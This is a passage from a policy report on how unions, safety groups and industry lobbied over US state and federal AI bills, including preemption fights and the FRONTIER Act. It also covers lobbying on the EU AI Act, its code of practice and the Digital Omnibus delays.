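In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which amends SB 243 to require risk assessments for child users and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). It also sets default limits on how long a child can chat. Within a year, child-safety groups had won back what they lost, and California now requires audits of companion chatbots but not of frontier models. Operators will at least have to get used to outside auditors, and legislators will find it harder to argue that nobody knows how to audit an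 AI system.

These groups can also gain support in Republican states, where unions have little influence. Of the 14 states that enacted companion-chatbot laws in early 2026, eight had a Republican governor and legislature. Unions do best where Democrats are in charge, and *California Unions Lobby for Workplace AI Rules* (Oxford, 2026) notes that Democrats hold supermajorities in Sacramento. The three states with full frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, are also Democratic. Unions are therefore strongest where frontier bills already have a good chance of passing, while a parents' group might get a frontier bill heard in Texas or Utah.

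### The argument over an alliance

One argument for an alliance between unions and safety groups is that both dislike letting AI companies regulate themselves. When Newsom signed the 2026 bills, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler attacked the Trump administration for supporting "self-regulation" and warned of "unregulated, untested AI", in a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions. The federation's leader, Lorena Gonzalez, said that regulation should ensure "we’re controlling this technology, not being controlled by it". She was talking about the workplace, but a researcher worried about rogue AI could have said the same. Safety groups would gain allies with many members and a record of getting a governor's attention, while unions would gain technical expertise and perhaps some money from safety donors.

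Free-market critics worry about what safety groups would have to support in return. Ball, for example, worries about mandatory professional review. Laye supports frontier safety duties but opposes bans on AI therapy, a position that would be hard to defend inside a coalition with therapists. If safety groups endorsed such bans to win allies, they would also confirm the suspicion that catastrophic risk is an excuse for protecting incumbents.

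Unions also have reasons to be cautious about allying with safety groups. Some safety advocates think a cap on computing power is necessary, but the building trades would probably leave an alliance that sought one. An alliance might therefore last only as long as the safety groups asked for modest laws.

Most of these objections are to sharing a bill or trading endorsements, and neither is necessary. The labour federation supported SB 53 without getting a job clause in it, and the grocers did not get involved. Protecting the contractors SB 53 left out, such as outside testers, from being punished for speaking up would be a natural cause to share, since unions have long done this for workers.

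## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025, unions and safety groups have both tried to stop Congress from preempting, or overriding, state AI laws. Unions want states to remain free to pass workplace bills such as California's SB 947, while safety groups want to keep the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois until Congress passes something at least as strict.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026.

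| Attempt | State laws it would override | Safety duties it offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Laws on AI and automated decisions, for ten years | None | Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1 in July 2025 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Much the same | None | Negotiators left it out in December 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None | States kept passing AI laws |
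| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A narrower set, with no end date | Audits, incident reports, a federal power to halt releases | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope unknown | Duty of care, a federal power to block releases | No published text that month |

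### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban also covered automated decision systems, so it directly threatened the unions' workplace bills. The AFL-CIO asked House members to remove the ban in its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, and in June it and 32 other labour organisations wrote to senators, according to *The National AFL-CIO & 32 Major Labor Organizations ‘Urge’ Senators* (2025).

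Even if every Democratic senator voted against the ban, at least four Republicans had to join them to defeat it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and were using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority, and a Republican vice president could break ties. Unions have little influence over most Republican senators, but Republican governors have much more. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties.

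The most important convert was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the state whose ELVIS Act protects singers from AI imitations. In late June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Calemine (2025), the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, told senators on 30 June that this version was in one way worse than the original, because it would block even long-standing common-law claims against AI companies if those claims imposed an "undue or disproportionate burden". Child-safety campaigners also attacked the compromise.

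Blackburn abandoned the deal the same day, saying it could leave technology companies free to exploit children, creators and conservatives. She then helped write the amendment that removed the ban, which the Senate adopted early the next morning.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, because even Cruz voted for the amendment once his deal had collapsed. All the groups objected within a few weeks, so the timing doesn't show which of them persuaded Blackburn. But she gave the same reasons as the child-safety groups and musicians, and didn't mention the workplace. The unions were probably not decisive, since the senators most likely to listen to them were Democrats who already opposed the ban. Calemine's letter itself cited officials of both parties, including governors and attorneys general, who wanted the ban removed.

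### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defence bill, which members of Congress are reluctant to vote against. On 20 November, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler urged House members, on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, to oppose the attempt (AFL-CIO, 2025). The bill text released on 7 December left preemption out.

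Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a later coalition letter, credits a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public. The signatories are hardly neutral, but the explanation is plausible. A defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked it, and Republicans were divided between those who favoured light regulation and those who defended states' rights (Goodwin, 2026).

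On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he also told the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

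On 20 March 2026, the White House released four pages of recommendations, which asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. The law firm Proskauer notes that these include laws against using AI for something that would be legal without it. That category could cover much of what unions want. For example, a manager can legally fire most American workers on a hunch, so a law that makes managers verify a computer's recommendation before acting on it restricts firing decisions made with AI more than those made without it.

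Blackburn published her own 291-page draft of "one federal rulebook for AI" at about the same time. She evidently objected to the terms she had been offered in 2025 rather than to preemption itself.

The unions responded with a letter from 40 organisations, led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. They wanted a federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules. By 7 May the Future of Life Institute, a safety group that had supported SB 1047, had also signed, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). This reversed the usual roles on state frontier bills, where unions had signed safety groups' letters.

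### What the Great American AI Act offered

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026).

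In return, Congress would have set its own rules for frontier developers. Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes them:

- Developers with over $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a safety framework.
- They would report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger.
- They would hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.
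- Breaking the rules on frameworks and reports could cost up to $1 million a day.

Much of this resembles California's SB 53, including the revenue threshold and the reporting deadlines, but the draft was stricter in several respects. A developer that broke the rules for 30 days could have owed $30 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Auditors would have judged whether a company's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, as well as whether the company followed it. The audits that California dropped would have checked only the latter. The draft also protected contractors who reported violations, whom SB 53 does not cover.

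The draft also had weaknesses. It would have replaced New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with a longer one. People harmed by a model couldn't have sued the auditor who approved it, which would have given auditors less reason to be careful. Like SB 53, the draft wouldn't have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The office didn't explain how federalizing the laws differed from preempting them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill would survive, which contradicts the sponsor's account.

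### Why unions rejected it

As written, the draft would have left most union-backed laws in place. It exempted laws on how people use AI, and Office of Lori Trahan (2026) specifically promised to preserve state labour and workplace protections. SB 947 should have survived because it regulates what employers do with software, and so should bans on AI therapy, which regulate who may offer a service.

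Unions rejected the draft anyway. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. They said they were echoing the AFL-CIO. Their statement discussed preemption but not the audits or any other clause.

The best explanation of their fears is in the letter that Demand Progress organised two weeks later. Its signatories argued that rules on using a model could not be kept separate from rules on developing it. If a state forbids chatbots to help people build biological weapons, companies comply mainly by training their models differently, and could therefore claim that the state is regulating development. The signatories thought such claims could threaten laws on civil rights, child safety and fraud. A company wouldn't have to win, because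 an attorney general with a small budget might give up before the case began.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, applied the same argument to work. ARI (2026) claimed that labour protections "inevitably reach the development layer", because a state can't fix a model that suppresses wages without changing how developers train it. SB 947 is a counterexample, since it makes employers check a model's output but requires nothing of its developer. But ARI's argument fits some union bills. California's failed AB 2027 would have stopped employers from using workers' data to train their replacements, and a company could easily have called that a rule on development.

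The threat of lawsuits is the stronger part of the argument. Courts would probably have upheld most state laws on chatbots or driverless cars, because the draft explicitly exempted the use of AI, but a state might have spent years in litigation first.

The draft also offered unions very little. Employers would have had to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, in the notice they already give 60 days ahead, and estimate the share of lost jobs it caused. The Labor Department would have forecast employment in at least 15 occupations and studied a programme to help displaced workers. None of this would have stopped or delayed a layoff. Trahan had compared the threat from AI to the closure of a clothing factory in her state, where Congress watched the jobs disappear, but her draft would mostly have given Congress more information about job losses.

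Unions may also have feared the precedent, because they win most of their AI laws at the state level and Congress could later have extended a three-year freeze or widened it to cover the workplace. They also had good reason to wait, with an election five months away. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats won the House, they would probably replace Trahan's plan with one of their own that conceded less on preemption.

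### Who signed, and who didn't

The Demand Progress letter lists nearly 140 names, including the service employees' and communications workers' unions, the Writers Guild of America West, Common Sense Media and several associations of songwriters and musicians. Three union locals signed alongside their national unions. The "Minnesota House of Representatives" is also listed, presumably because one member signed.

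The Alliance for Secure AI was the only group on the list devoted mainly to safety from advanced AI. Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 53, also signed, but no national association of doctors, lawyers or therapists did. The draft barely affected licensing laws, so these professions had little reason to join a dispute over who regulates model training.

State politicians were the group most evenly balanced between the parties. Axios reported that more than 200 legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter". Democratic Representative Ted Lieu described "intense" opposition from labour, civil-rights and safety groups, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*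 (2026).

The technology industry was not united behind the draft either. NetChoice, the trade association that had fought New York's RAISE Act, warned that "aggressive" audits could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner.

### Safety groups changed their position in seven weeks

In June, the leading safety groups that commented sided with the unions. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not justify preempting state safeguards.

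Trahan and Obernolte then rewrote the safety part of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). They narrowed the preemption clause and tightened the rules on audits and incident reports. The new bill was based on the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, so it omitted the chapter on workers.

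*What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored both of California's frontier bills, thought it "meaningfully better" than the draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge moved from opposing the draft to endorsing the bill, according to Capitol Releases. The press release includes no quote from a union. Sponsors leave critics out of their press releases, but Trahan's office would probably have quoted a union that supported the bill.

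ARI was less satisfied. Carson objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start at once and never expire, although the market for auditors would take years to develop. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. ARI also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations, and that courts might interpret the preemption clause broadly enough to cover state laws protecting patients and consumers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which liked the bill more, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

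The alliance between unions and safety groups therefore held against a broad override and began to weaken when Congress offered a narrower one. This was predictable, because a federal audit law could give safety groups most of what they wanted but would give unions nothing. Still, there is no sign that unions campaigned against the FRONTIER Act as they had against the June draft. The narrower clause threatened workplace laws less, so they may have lost interest.

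### A Senate draft that could block a release

Senate negotiators have considered a much stricter law than any state has passed. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would also be able to block the release of some models. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but would have let them make the first judgement about whether it did.

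According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), one version of the Senate draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published the text, so it was impossible to tell which ones.

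John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They disagreed about who should test the models and how much power the government should have. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered their bill the most likely route to a federal law that year. By the end of the month, News From The States (2026), in *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, judged that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's larger dangers before the midterms.

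In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules.

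The election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. House Democrats had promised their own framework by the end of 2026. To enact a law, Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

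### Does opposing preemption block a stronger federal law?

So far, opposition seems to have improved the federal proposals. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting any safety rules in return. A year later, the June draft included audits, and seven weeks of criticism led to a bill that several safety groups preferred. Trahan's office attributes the changes to stakeholder feedback, although it doesn't say whose. If everyone had accepted the moratorium, states would have lost their power to pass frontier laws before SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 existed.

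Opposition to preemption could do more harm to safety from now on. The White House and much of the industry want a federal law to preempt state laws, so a safety bill that doesn't is unlikely to pass while Trump is president. The AFL-CIO asked Congress in 2025 to oppose any preemption. If unions held Democrats to that position, they could block a law that gave the government power to stop a dangerous release, even if it left every workplace law in place. That would be a case of labour weakening frontier safety, but it hasn't happened yet. The reported disputes in the Senate were about testing and federal power, and there are no reports that unions caused the delay.

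The signatories of the Demand Progress letter took a more conditional position, saying that Congress should not take away state laws until it offered "far stronger protections". They also complained that the June draft wouldn't keep a dangerous product off the market, which the Senate draft might do. Signatories who meant this objection seriously would have to consider such a bill on its merits, though they could still fairly ask whether it overrode laws unrelated to catastrophe.

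The timing of preemption matters a lot to safety groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws provide 40 points of safety a year, while a federal law provides 30 a year until its auditors are ready and 70 a year after that. Over six years, the state laws provide 240 points. The federal law provides 340 if the auditors are ready after two years, but only 220 if they take five. In the five-year case, keeping the state laws in force until the audits begin would raise the total to 270. This delay is therefore worth more to safety groups than a promise that preemption will expire later.

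Unions would lose nothing from such a delay, and they could also ask for an explicit exemption for laws on hiring, pay, monitoring and dismissal. An alliance that asked for both would be more likely to survive the negotiations than one that opposed every federal bill.

### The permitting bill

Unions took a different side on a bill that could help AI companies build faster. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, introduced in September 2026, speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines and energy projects, and narrows environmental reviews. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. It then went to Trump, who had promised to sign it.

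Blum (2026) points out in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centres. The bill makes large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich's office estimated that they could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

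Critics and supporters of Congress's permitting bill both exaggerated. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, called it a covert rescue of the AI industry, while some supporters claimed it wouldn't help data centres at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both views.

Union groups joined business in praising the bill's passage, Blum reported, while most environmental groups opposed it. Unions are split over data centres, so this support probably doesn't represent all of labour. But it shows the limits of the coalition against preemption, since some of the labour movement wants states to regulate AI and also wants AI infrastructure built as fast as possible.

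## Lobbying on the EU AI Act

American unions and safety groups have mostly pursued separate bills. The European Union addressed both kinds of concerns in one law, the AI Act of 2024, which covers the most powerful AI models and the software employers use to manage staff. The Act is therefore a good place to check whether job rules weaken safety rules when both are in the same law.

### How the Act became law

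The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then prepared their own versions. From June 2023, negotiators from all three met in closed meetings called "trilogues". They reached a deal that December after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved it in March 2024.

Lobbyists could try to influence the text at each stage by advising the Commission before it wrote anything, persuading the members of Parliament who drafted its position, or working through a friendly government in the Council. The trilogues are the hardest stage to study. Much of the evidence comes from company papers sent to the Swedish government and made public by Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the documents it published are more reliable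 than its conclusions.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No specific duties | Risk and transparency duties for all foundation models | Transparency duties for most models, risk duties for the most powerful | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Employment systems | Always high-risk | High-risk, but companies could opt out | High-risk, with a narrower opt-out | Rules delayed to December 2027 |
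| Employers' duties to workers | None | Consult them before introducing AI | Inform them about high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 |

### What groups told the Commission in 2020

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission asked the public how strictly to regulate AI. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 replies from organisations in the EU. It averaged each organisation's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to six questions about the importance of mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping.

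Businesses averaged 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and non-governmental organisations 4.72, with higher scores meaning support for stricter rules. Technology firms scored slightly lower than other businesses, but the difference could easily be chance. Businesses wanted laxer rules in countries with stronger AI industries. Their predicted score was about 4.1 in countries with the strongest industries and 4.4 in those with the weakest. Three years later, France and Germany led the resistance to rules on models, which fits this pattern.

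The study doesn't show what unions alone wanted, because it grouped them with public authorities and others in a category that averaged 4.76. One union asked the EU to ban any software that makes decisions about workers, or is part of a safety-critical system, if nobody can explain its decisions. The high scores are also weak evidence of what companies would accept in practice, since a company can call human oversight important without committing to anything. And the consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it didn't cover the models that later caused the biggest fight.

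### Money and meetings

Technology companies and their associations declared €97 million in yearly EU lobbying costs in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's count of the EU's Transparency Register. By 2025, the total had reached €151 million and the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Euronews (2025) reported that the ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million of the €151 million.

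The 2026 figure of €73 million is about half the earlier one, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2026 study covered only companies and associations that spend more than €1 million a year (Freund, 2026, *From Big Tech to Big Pharma*). None of these totals separates AI lobbying from lobbying on other subjects. Budgets are also growing in other industries. LobbyControl (2026), a German watchdog that helped compile the figures, found that Hydrogen Europe's budget rose by more in a year than Amazon's.

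Meeting records are more useful because they give a subject. Senior Commission officials declared 97 meetings on AI in roughly the first ten months of 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. Members of the European Parliament declared 277, two-thirds of them with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory identified these meetings by searching their titles for AI and classified the lobbyists itself. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of the senior Commission meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent, compared with the 87 per cent implied by its earlier figures, so the share evidently depends on the period or the method.

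A bigger limitation is that the EU register doesn't cover lobbying of national governments. The German start-up Aleph Alpha met with German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023, and those meetings may have mattered more than any of the lobbying recorded in Brussels.

### Duties on the most powerful models

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use, so it had few rules for models that could be used for many purposes. In late 2022 the Council suggested applying some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left the details to the Commission. In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament declared 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year.

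By June, Parliament had settled on separate duties for foundation models, its name for general-purpose models that other products can build on. Its text would have required developers to address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The Observatory thinks lobbying caused the change. That is a reasonable guess, but separate duties also suit a general-purpose model better than rules written for recruitment software or medical devices.

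In October the negotiators considered a stricter tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Google asked them to reject it. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked that the duties cover only the most capable models. The press reported the plan for tiers four days later, so Microsoft probably had a source inside the talks.

The talks broke down on 9 November. Germany, France and Italy turned against any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three governments' short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limitations. There would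 be no sanctions at first, and no stricter tier for the most powerful models. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the American companies

Aleph Alpha had made the same argument in papers obtained by LobbyControl. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had attended a retreat with the entire German cabinet that August.

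France's Mistral was a few months old and had about 20 employees. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022. In office he had said that "we need more regulation" of AI, but after leaving he helped organise a letter from 150 European companies warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. After a dinner with Macron, the founder of another French start-up, Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and heard the president announce a policy based on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony, though a founder has reasons to exaggerate his influence.

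The two start-ups had good access, and their governments adopted their position. But France and Germany also wanted AI companies of their own to compete with American ones, and might have resisted the rules without much persuasion.

The American companies had been lobbying for longer. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing is suspicious, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

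### Researchers and safety groups on the other side

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) argued against exempting foundation models. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also argued with O on social media about former ministers who lobby on their old subjects. Euronews (2023) reported that AI experts signed an open letter to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy in late November, and that others wrote separately to the German government. An earlier brief by AI researchers, published by the Mozilla Foundation, made the main technical argument, that companies building on a model can't effectively fix risks that come from the model itself.

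These groups didn't all trust each other. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted strict rules on models, but thought talk of existential risk helped the big companies get access to politicians and distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

### What each side got

The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations pose "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Developers of models above it must also test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

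The Observatory called this a major victory for Big Tech. Most of Parliament's proposed duties did disappear, including checks on fundamental rights, as did the compulsory independent audits from October. But the three governments did badly against their own requests. They had asked for self-regulation, a single tier and no initial sanctions, and they got binding duties, two tiers and fines.

The start-ups got much more of what they wanted than their governments did. The Observatory noted that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the systemic-risk duties. Mistral's chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

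The American companies had mixed results. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the final Act doesn't require outside auditors. Microsoft also wanted the risk duties to apply only to the most capable models, and they do. Google failed to stop the stricter tier for those models, and neither company got rid of the copyright rules.

### What authors and performers gained

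*Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that European industry lobbied against rules on foundation models while the creative sector lobbied for them. Copyright gave creative workers a direct interest in regulating models. A novelist can't find out whether a model was trained on her books unless its developer discloses the training data, and a law that covered only applications wouldn't require that disclosure.

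In September 2023, thirteen organisations of writers, actors, musicians, journalists and other creative workers issued a *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act*. They demanded the right to refuse the use of their work in training, payment when they agreed to it, disclosure of training data and clear labels on AI-generated content.

The groups wrote again on 23 November, two weeks after the talks broke down. In the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023), they said they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace real obligations on foundation models with self-regulation. The signatories included international federations of actors' and musicians' unions, and a federation of journalists that belongs to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

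The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't require consent or payment for using copyrighted works. The groups had also asked negotiators not to mention an existing EU rule that lets companies mine published works unless the owner opts out, but the final text cites it. The Act makes AI companies mark generated content but has lighter disclosure rules for artistic and satirical deepfakes, an exception the groups had opposed. In the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance's *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act*, they nevertheless welcomed the Act as a first step.

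### What the trade unions gained

The Act lists software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, so its makers must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Unions wanted this, but the Commission suggested it first. ETUC (2022) quotes a February 2020 discussion paper in which the Commission said recruitment software should always count as high-risk. ETUC adopted its first resolution on AI five months later.

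The unions therefore had to defend the listing. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to treat all employment systems as high-risk instead of assessing them case by case. Parliament then let companies opt out by declaring that their system posed no significant risk. More than a hundred civil-society groups objected that this let companies decide whether the law applied to them, and Parliament's own lawyers criticised a later version for the same reason. The negotiators kept an opt-out anyway, but it doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, so software that scores workers should still count as high-risk.

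The duty to inform workers was a clearer union gain. The Commission's proposal had no rules on how employers used AI, as ETUC complained in *MEPs leave workers’ rights loophole in AI Act*. Parliament's version would have made employers consult workers and their unions before introducing AI. The final Act only makes them inform workers and their representatives about high-risk systems. industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, regretted that consultation had moved to a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that explains the law.

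Unions also secured a clause that lets national governments and collective agreements protect workers better than the Act does. This clause could be more valuable than the duty to inform, because it keeps the Act from capping workers' rights, as American unions fear federal preemption would. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, California's unions gave up even a notice requirement similar to the duty to inform.

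ETUC's main demand was for a directive on algorithms at work, separate from the AI Act. It has wanted this directive since 2022 and repeated the request in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*. The directive would let workers challenge and overturn AI decisions about their jobs, and would require employers to involve unions. Parliament has since called for rules on AI at work, and ETUC wants the Commission to put them in its planned Quality Jobs Act. Employers are resisting. Their group on the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU, proposed a counter-opinion to a report on "pro-worker AI" and lost by 136 votes to 112, according to EESC's *Pro-worker AI*.

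### The code of practice

The Act only outlines the duties of developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen experts led the drafting of the code. Companies had a strong interest in the code because they could face billions in fines for breaking the Act's duties, as The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe’s AI Act* reported.

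In early 2025, Meta called the second draft of the AI Code of Practice "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). But members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act warned the Commission against weakening the rules to please President Trump, according to *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025).

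The final code came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks developers of systemic-risk models to write safety frameworks and, with some exceptions, to let outside evaluators test their models. For companies that sign, that restores part of what the negotiators dropped in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and signed only the safety chapter. It could do so because the drafters had put the copyright rules for creators in a separate chapter.

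### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 45 business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock stop" on the Act. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reported that Mistral had joined the call. Dozens of start-ups had published a similar letter days earlier. In October the Commission still said it wasn't considering a pause. Three weeks later it proposed one for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments.

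Parliament gave final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including employment software, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices moved to August 2028.

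Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) attribute the Omnibus largely to lobbying by the big technology companies. The business letters asked for much the same change before the Commission changed its mind, which is decent evidence of influence. But the delay also had a practical reason. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU delayed the rules and changed little of substance.

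Unions were unhappy for the opposite reason. After an earlier vote on the Omnibus, industriAll Europe said Parliament had weakened parts of the Act that mattered for workers' safety. The final Omnibus lets makers of machinery with AI follow only the machinery safety rules. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer products face the high-risk rules.

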